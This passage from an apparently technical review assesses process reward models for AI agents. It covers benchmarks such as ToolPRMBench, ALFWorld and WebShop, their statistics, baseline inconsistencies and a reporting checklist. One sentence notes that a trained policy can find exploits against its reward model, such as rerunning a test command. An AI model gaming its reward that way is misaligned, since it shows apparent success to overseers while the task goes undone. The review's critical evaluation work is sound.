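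On WebArena tasks, the eight-billion-parameter WebShepherd reached a trajectory accuracy of 85.0%. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to do the same job, scored 5.0% without a checklist and 15.0% with one. All the WebArena results are multiples of 5, which suggests the test used only 20 tasks. If so, the checklist improved GPT-4o-mini's score by just two tasks, but WebShepherd's lead of at least 14 tasks is large enough to trust.

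A second measure, mean reciprocal rank, averages scores of 1 when the expert's action is ranked first, 1/2 when it is ranked second, and so on. Ranking five actions at random would score 45.7% on average. On WebArena, GPT-4o-mini scored 34.4% without a checklist and 60.0% with one, which is better evidence that checklists help.

The test treats the expert's action as the only right answer. When collecting training data, Kim and colleagues noticed that some alternative actions were equally valid, such as clicking on a search box before typing into it, and used rules to filter them out. If any remained in a test of this kind, the test would penalise a PRM for preferring them.

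*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem more carefully. Its 984 items come from four sets of tasks in which agents call software tools. Each item contains the history, a correct action and a plausible wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. In one item, a user asks the agent to copy some files into another folder. The copy tool works only in the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first, but the wrong action tries to copy the files immediately.

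Li and colleagues collected wrong actions in two ways. For some tasks, they had a model propose an action at one point in a correct run and kept the action if it differed from the recorded one. For others, they had an agent attempt the whole task, and if it failed, a language model found the first mistake and wrote a correction. The second method captures situations that arise only after an agent has been working on its own for a while.

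Three language models then voted on whether the supposedly correct action was better. Li and colleagues kept items with three votes in favour, dropped those with none, and had people check some of the disputed ones. In a sample of 100 verified items, the votes agreed with human judgement 96% of the time.

The table shows some of the results. Li and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B on 70% of the items in BFCL and ToolSandbox and tested them on the rest.

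| Model | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| WebShepherd-8B | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-4B after supervised fine-tuning | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B after GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

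The small model trained with GRPO has the highest average, but only because of BFCL. On the other three sets, it averages 76.0, compared with about 85 for Claude and GPT-5. Claude and GPT-5 did worse than guessing on BFCL, although both had voted on its labels. When they voted, they were shown which action was supposed to be correct, which may have made them too ready to agree. BFCL may therefore contain more wrong labels than the overall 96% suggests, or doing well on it may depend on conventions that a model can learn only from BFCL's training items.

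### Whether a good score predicts a better agent

Li and colleagues tested this by using different reward models to choose among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL. Reward models with higher benchmark scores produced larger gains, and those scoring below 50% often made the agent worse. This supports using the benchmark to screen out bad reward models, although the agents' tasks came from the same sources as the benchmark's items.

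Kim and colleagues also used WebShepherd to guide a GPT-4o-mini agent's search on WebArena-lite. The agent completed 34.6% of the tasks, 10.9 points more than when GPT-4o-mini evaluated its own actions, and at a tenth of the cost. This gain is much smaller than the gap of at least 70 points on WebRewardBench. WebShepherd's 49.2% on ToolPRMBench also shows that a good score on web pages is little evidence of performance with other kinds of tools.

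The evidence is weaker for training. Rahman and colleagues compared two of their PRMs on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution. The PRM that only marked steps scored 67.5, and the one that also explained its marks scored 65.7. But the model trained with the explaining PRM averaged 47.4% on six sets of problems, compared with 44.1% for the model trained with the other PRM.

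The wrong actions in a fixed benchmark come from agents that never trained against the reward model being tested, so the benchmark may miss exploits, such as rerunning a test command, that a policy finds only after training against that model for some time. A more relevant test would compare the PRM's ranking of the current policy's actions with the results of repeated runs, as *From Outcomes to Steps* did for critics. Repeating this test during training would show whether the ranking was getting worse, but it would require the same success check that would reveal the decline directly.

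## Testing small agents on ALFWorld and WebShop

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by the success rate of an agent that learned from it. For small agents, they mostly measure this on ALFWorld and WebShop. But test tasks, step limits and prompts differ between studies, so success rates on the same benchmark often aren't comparable.

### Splits, scores and step limits

ALFWorld has six types of task: put an object somewhere; examine it under a lamp; clean, heat or cool it before putting it away (three types); or put two objects in the same place. Its two test sets are 140 "seen" games in rooms from the training games and 134 "unseen" games in new rooms.

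ALFWorld's unseen games aren't consistently harder than its seen ones. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports that ALFWorld's hand-coded expert solves 83.6% of the seen games and 90.3% of the unseen ones. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO did better on the seen games, solving 97.1% of them and 91.8% of the unseen ones.

WebShop's average score, which gives partial credit, and its success rate, which counts only perfect purchases, can rank agents differently. A 1.5-billion-parameter agent in *STAPO* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) had an average score of 85.9 and a success rate of 69.0%. Another agent of the same size, in *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), had a lower average score, 83.7, but a higher success rate, 71.9%. The *STAPO* agent had the higher average because its imperfect purchases earned more partial credit,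 about 55 points on average, compared with 42.

*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports only an "average reward", which it describes as a completion rate. Its 1.5B agent gets 0.663 on WebShop. It's unclear whether to compare this number with other papers' scores or with their success rates, which are often 10 to 20 points lower than the scores.

The number of WebShop test tasks ranges from 100 in Xi's experiments to the standard 500. Step limits range from 25 to 50 on ALFWorld and from 6 to 30 on WebShop. On ALFWorld, the limit largely determines what counts as a failure, because a run normally ends early only if the agent succeeds. For example, Wen and colleagues report that a GRPO agent averaged 15.4 steps per run overall and 11.3 in successful runs. Since 78.1% of its runs succeeded, the failed runs must have averaged about 30 steps, which is presumably the limit. An agent that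 needs 35 steps to search a large kitchen would fail under that limit but succeed in Qi and colleagues' experiments, which allow 50.

### How much of a difference is chance

Choudhury's best AgentPRM policy solved 88.1% of the unseen games. With 134 games, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.881 \times 0.119}{134}} \approx 0.055$$

or about 5.5 percentage points either way. (Choudhury's captions mention 136 games, but 88.1% is 118 out of 134, and no whole number of games out of 136 gives that percentage.) InversePRM's 86.6% is only two games lower.

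Comparing two agents on the same games means counting the games that only one of them solved. If the better agent solved every game the other did and a few more, it would need a lead of six games, or 4.5 points, before the chance of such a one-sided result between equally good agents fell below 5%. Usually each agent solves some games that the other doesn't. If they disagree on 20 games, the better one has to solve at least 15 of them to meet the same threshold, a lead of ten games or 7.5 points. Readers can check this only if a paper publishes the result of each game.

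On WebShop, a success rate of 75% has a margin of about 8.5 points with 100 tasks and 3.8 points with 500.

Many papers instead report the spread over three random seeds, which measures how much the result changes when researchers repeat the training. It doesn't include variation from the choice of test games, because all three agents play the same ones. A small spread can therefore make a result look more precise than it is.

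### Step credit without a reward model

A learned reward model is worth training only if it does better than methods that compute credit for each step from outcomes alone. Those methods use the same runs and the same success check but don't require training a second model.

The standard example is GiGPO, which compares actions that the agent took in identical states. It runs each task several times and finds the states that occur more than once. For every visit to such a state, it computes the discounted return $R_t$ from that step on and compares it with the other visits:

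$$A^S(a_t) = \frac{R_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the returns in the group. It then adds this step advantage to the advantage of the whole run, normally with equal weight.

Suppose an agent sees the same countertop with a mug in four runs. In two runs it goes to the sink and completes the hot-cup task, once after five more steps and once after nine. In the other two it takes the mug and fails. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the returns are 0.77, 0.63, 0 and 0, and the step advantages are about +1.19, +0.79, −0.99 and −0.99. GiGPO thus trains the agent to prefer the sink, and the faster route after it, without a reward model.

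Dividing by $\sigma$ can exaggerate small differences. If a group contains only two successes, one after five steps and one after six, the returns are 0.77 and 0.74, but the advantages are +1 and −1.

States that occur only once are the larger problem. There is no other visit to compare them with, so their step advantage is zero, and the agent learns from them only through the result of the whole run, as it would under GRPO. Qi and colleagues note that repeated visits become rarer when the agent has many possible actions. Wang and colleagues, whose milestone method is called BEACON, say repeated visits also become rarer during training, as the agent improves and its runs diverge.

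GiGPO also learns nothing when every run fails. When Qi and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-8B on WebShop, the model made no perfect purchases at first, and its success rate stayed at zero. STAPO adds an extra reward to GiGPO at steps where the model's uncertainty is unusual for that state. The reward is larger when hiding the goal and the history would change the model's action more. This reward doesn't depend on success, and the same model began to learn when trained with it.

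### Results for 1.5-billion-parameter agents

Several methods from 2026 improve on GiGPO, but most use something besides outcomes.

BEACON relies on its hand-written subgoal rules. If the agent reaches subgoal $k$ at step $t_k$, every earlier step since the previous subgoal gets the reward

$$r_t = R_{\text{ms}}\,\gamma^{\,t_k - t}$$

where $R_{\text{ms}}$ is the reward for reaching the subgoal. BEACON subtracts the average reward per step among the runs that reached the same subgoal, and adds the result to the whole run's advantage.

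Suppose two runs reach the subgoal of heating a cup, one in three steps after picking it up and the other in six. At $\gamma = 0.95$ and $R_{\text{ms}} = 1$, the average reward per step is about 0.92. Relative to this average, the heating step gets +0.08 in both runs, while the first of the six steps in the slower run gets −0.14. These rewards measure only how soon the subgoal followed, so a necessary step gets less credit just because it comes earlier.

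Wang and colleagues report success rates of 91.4% on ALFWorld and 75.6% on WebShop. Without the whole-run advantage, the ALFWorld rate fell to 23.4%, because an agent can reach subgoals in ways that don't lead to success. The WebShop rate fell only to 67.9%. With subgoals at five random positions in each run, the ALFWorld rate was 74.2%, barely above GRPO's 72.8%, so the gain depends on where the rules place the subgoals.

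BEACON's largest gain over GRPO was on "long" tasks. Each method's score on long tasks is identical to its score on tasks with two objects, so the gain is for only one type of task, and the unseen set has only 17 games of that type. The result also comes from a single random seed.

TrajEvolve learns which steps were unnecessary. It takes a successful run, removes one action and any later actions that depend on it, and replays the rest. If the task still succeeds, the removed steps were unnecessary. For example, an agent might heat and store a mug before finding the cup it needs. Without the step that takes the mug, the agent can't heat or store the mug, but it still completes the task with the cup, so all the steps with the mug are unnecessary.

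A classifier learns to predict these labels and gives the policy a bonus for necessary steps. TrajEvolve also edits old runs by removing redundant steps or restarting just before a mistake, and trains on the new versions. The classifier is a learned PRM, although its labels come from replays instead of estimated values.

These labels are assigned in hindsight. A visit to an empty cabinet is labelled redundant because removing it doesn't change the result, even if that cabinet was the most sensible place to look. Penalising such visits may still teach the agent where objects usually are.

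The table compares success rates for agents based on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The GRPO and GiGPO results are from Wen and colleagues' own runs.

| Method | Source of step credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 78.1 | 58.3 |
| GiGPO | Repeated states | 86.7 | 67.2 |
| STAPO | Repeated states and a reward for using the history | 92.2 | 69.0 |
| BEACON | Hand-written subgoals | 91.4 | 75.6 |
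| TrajEvolve | Classifier trained on replays | 92.2 | 71.9 |

TrajEvolve's 5.5-point lead over GiGPO on ALFWorld is too large to be explained by the variation between its three seeds. However, removing the edited runs hurt performance more than removing the step credit, so much of the gain comes from better training data. BEACON and TrajEvolve differ by 0.8 points on ALFWorld, which is one game in BEACON's 128-sample evaluation.

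Shi and colleagues also found that step credit made a small contribution. In R3L, the model reads its failed run, identifies the step where it went wrong and tries again from there. Training then updates only the steps after that point. R3L reached an average reward of 0.928 on ALFWorld, compared with 0.720 for GRPO. When Shi and colleagues spread the credit over the whole run instead, the reward fell only to 0.914. It fell to 0.881 when they stopped giving extra weight to successful runs.

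### Baselines that move more than the methods

The same baseline can score very differently from paper to paper. The next table shows ALFWorld success rates for 1.5B agents trained with three standard methods.

| Reported by | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 54.4 | 72.8 | 86.7 |
| Wen and colleagues | 64.8 | 78.1 | 86.7 |
| Chen and Chen, unseen games | 50.7 | 60.5 | 79.1 |

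GRPO's scores differ by almost 18 points, more than three times TrajEvolve's lead over GiGPO. Chen and Chen tested models that others had published, so differences in training may explain part of the gap between GRPO's scores.

Copying baselines from earlier papers hides the problem. Qi and colleagues say they took their PPO and GRPO results from the GiGPO paper. BEACON reports the same numbers for both methods, to the decimal, on every task type, which suggests the same origin. If so, the baselines may have had a different step limit or different test games from BEACON.

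With 7B models, step credit seems to matter less on ALFWorld. GiGPO's lead over GRPO is 13 points in the results that Qi and colleagues copied, but less than one point in Wen and colleagues' own runs (88.3% versus 87.5%). In Shi and colleagues' experiments, plain GRPO reached an average reward of 0.933, close to R3L's 0.948.

On WebShop, GiGPO's success rate with a 7B model is 68.8% in Wen and colleagues' runs and 84.1% in the iStar paper, where iStar led it by 2.4 points. No learned PRM has yet shown a clear advantage over GiGPO on ALFWorld or WebShop. These benchmarks may also be poorly suited to revealing one, because their states repeat often, which GiGPO needs. A PRM should help most in environments where states rarely repeat.

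### Agents with a few million parameters

*ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova et al., 2026) examines how much language ability ALFWorld and WebShop require by training agents of 5 to 50 million parameters from random weights. Each agent first learned to imitate a larger model's successful runs and then trained with PPO.

In a modified version of ALFWorld, instructions leave out information, such as where to put the object, and the agent can ask up to eight questions. With PPO, an agent of about 5 million parameters solved 74.4% of 134 test tasks, averaged over three seeds. Its expert, a version of Gemma with 26 billion parameters, solved 67.9%. More parameters didn't always help, since after imitation alone the 10-million-parameter agent solved 67.2% and the 50-million-parameter agent 41.0%.

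One PPO agent had solved 93.3% of the 60 validation tasks, almost 19 points more than the test average. Harder test tasks or differences between seeds may explain part of the gap, but reporting only validation results would have made performance look much better.

For WebShop, Sorokin and colleagues used a catalogue of 1,000 products instead of the full 1.18 million. An agent of about 10 million parameters succeeded in 67.2% of runs near the end of training, close to its expert's 70%. The 67.2% isn't comparable with BEACON's 75.6% because it comes from training runs, and because the right product should be easier to find in a small catalogue.

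### What success on ALFWorld requires

Chen and Chen solved ALFWorld without a language model. Their script, Patrol, counts where each kind of object was in the training games. In a new game, it visits the most likely places first, opens any that are closed, and looks for the target object. When it finds the object, it follows a fixed sequence of actions for that type of task, such as taking, heating and placing it.

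Patrol solved all 134 unseen games, taking 9.7 steps on average, and 138 of the 140 seen games. In one of its two failures, a ladle was on a dining table that the script would have checked only after 27 cabinets.

The script doesn't have to read the observations. Many trained agents receive a list of currently possible commands, and "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears on it only when the bowl is there. A version of Patrol that reads only this list also solved every unseen game.

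A high success rate therefore doesn't show that an agent understands what it sees. To find out what trained agents use, Chen and Chen changed the games in several ways:

- They removed all the observations but kept the command list.
- They added decoy commands for taking the target object at every location, so the list no longer revealed where it was.
- They made 30% of the commands that handle objects fail without changing anything.
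- They added a hint about the object's location, either true or false.

The table shows success rates on the unseen games.

| Agent | Normal | No observations | Decoys | Both | Failing commands | True hint | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 1.5B | 50.7 | 25.4 | 42.5 | 9.7 | 41.8 | 73.9 | 34.3 |
| GRPO, 1.5B | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 | 52.2 | 77.6 | 38.8 |
| GiGPO, 1.5B | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 | 67.2 | 91.8 | 61.9 |
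| GiGPO, 7B | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 99.3 | 64.9 |

The 7B agent still solved three quarters of the games without observations, but less than a quarter when the list was also unreliable. It evidently uses both sources and can often solve a game with only one of them.

The true hint raised the agent's score from 123 games to 133, so almost all of its failures came from not finding the object in time. A reward model could provide most of the remaining improvement just by learning where objects usually are, so a gain at this level is weak evidence that the reward model's scores reflect good reasoning.

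Chen and Chen also edited single states from the expert's runs and measured how much the probability of the right next action changed. A score of 1 means the agent fully followed the change, and 0 means it ignored it. The 7B agent scored 0.50 for changes to the observation and 0.25 for changes to the list, while the 1.5B GiGPO agent scored 0.24 and 0.44. An agent with a higher success rate can therefore also differ in which part of the input it relies on more.

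Both GiGPO agents barely responded to reports of failure. When a successful command appeared to return "Nothing happens", the 7B agent's response was only 0.03. In complete games with failing commands, it repeated the failed command in 13 of 403 cases. It usually noticed the failure later, when the next command wasn't available, and needed 7.4 extra steps per game. Patrol fell from 100% to 33.6% in these games, but adding one rule, to repeat any command that returned "Nothing happens", restored it to 100%.

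Chen and Chen acknowledge that the decoy commands and random failures in these tests never occurred during training, so the agents may have lacked practice rather than the ability to perceive. Training an agent on the changed games would test which explanation is correct. Agents that never receive a command list may also read observations more carefully.

### What multi-turn training improves

A success rate also doesn't show which decisions improved. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines this by comparing models before and after training. Its main tasks are FrozenLake (a grid puzzle), programming with test feedback, function calls from BFCL, and database queries. It doesn't use ALFWorld or WebShop.

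The first experiment varied the limit on turns. The next table shows how often Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, succeeded in at least one of eight attempts before and after training with GRPO. The short limit is a quarter of the full one.

| Task | Before, short limit | After, short limit | Before, full limit | After, full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
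| Programming | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| Function calls | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| Database queries | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

Training helped on every task with the full limit and on none with the short one. The short limit makes some grid puzzles and function-call tasks impossible, but a program or query can in principle be correct on the first attempt. If the same is true of ALFWorld, gains from training will be larger in papers that allow 50 steps than in those that allow 25.

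Zhu and colleagues then compared single actions. They put both versions of the model in the same states, sampled 16 actions from each, and scored them. In FrozenLake, they calculated exactly how good each action would be if the agent played perfectly afterwards. In programming, the score was the share of tests that the program passed.

The trained model chose better actions in 42.8% of the FrozenLake states and 46.8% of the programming states. But just after a deliberately introduced mistake, it chose better actions in 65.7% of the FrozenLake states and 67.3% of the programming states. It also completed the task more often from those states, by 51.3% to 38.6% in FrozenLake and 38.5% to 22.9% in programming. Its advantage was larger later in a run. Training seems to have taught the model to recover and keep going more than to choose well at each step.

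The FrozenLake scores assume perfect play after the action, but the agent continues with its own imperfect policy. A cautious move that would be worse for a perfect player may be better for this agent. Similarly, an unfinished program that passes few tests may still produce useful feedback. The results therefore don't prove that training led the agent to make choices that were worse for it.

Good recovery is compatible with Chen and Chen's finding that agents ignore failed commands, because the mistakes differ. A wrong move in FrozenLake changes the agent's position, and a broken program fails its tests. In ALFWorld, a failed command changes nothing, and the agent may not react until something else goes wrong. It then often recovers, which is why the 7B agent still solved 87.3% of those games within 50 steps. A shorter limit would leave less time to recover.

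These results support using process rewards, provided the rewards are accurate. In FrozenLake, training on exact action values made the agent more successful when it had few turns, and so did GiGPO. On function calls, where exact values weren't available, GiGPO and PPO did little better than GRPO under tight limits. Zhu and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge single steps, but its rewards weren't reliable on every task. They didn't test a PRM trained on the agent's own runs.

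BudgetMix, a simpler proposed remedy, varies the turn limit during training. Each task gets a random limit between 10% and 100% of the full one, and the prompt includes the number of turns left. Averaged over three training methods, two model sizes and four tasks, this raised success by 7.5 points at a quarter of the full limit and by about one point at the full limit. Any test of whether a PRM helps an agent work faster should include BudgetMix for comparison, since it requires no extra model.

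### Comparisons with larger models

Papers on small agents often report that these agents beat much larger models. BEACON's 1.5B agent, for example, solved 91.4% of ALFWorld games, compared with 48.0% for GPT-4o and 60.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The small agent had been trained on thousands of similar games, while the larger models were only prompted.

GPT-4o's score also varies between experiments. It solved 65.7% of games in Choudhury and Sodhi's tests, 48.0% in Wang and colleagues' table and 45.3% in Wen and colleagues'. The highest and lowest scores differ by about 20 points, or 27 of the 134 unseen games. Different prompts and test conditions probably explain most of this difference.

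Both models are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, so beating them says nothing about current frontier models.

Sorokin and colleagues do include recent models in another environment, a survival game called Crafter. Their agent, with 12.6 million parameters, earned an average of 18.5 of the game's 22 achievements after practicing for 50 million decisions. Published scores were 16.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 15.0 for Claude Opus 5. The comparison is loose because the small agent saw images while the others read text. It also covers only one game, which only the small agent had practiced at length, so it isn't evidence that the small agent is more capable in general.

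### A checklist for reporting results

- Name the test set, give the number of tasks solved as well as the percentage, and explain how you chose the final version of the agent.
- State the step limit, the length of the history in the prompt, and whether the agent sees a list of possible commands. For WebShop, add the size of the catalogue.
- Report both WebShop's average score and its success rate.
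- Give the sampling error and the variation between seeds separately, and publish the result of every task so that others can compare agents on the same tasks.
- Train GRPO and GiGPO in the same code, with the same number of runs, instead of copying their scores.
- Count all the data behind the reward model, including demonstrations, replays and extra rollouts.
- Separate results with best-of-N or search from results with a single attempt.
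- Test at two or more step limits, and include a simple script and at least one changed version of the environment, such as one in which commands sometimes fail.
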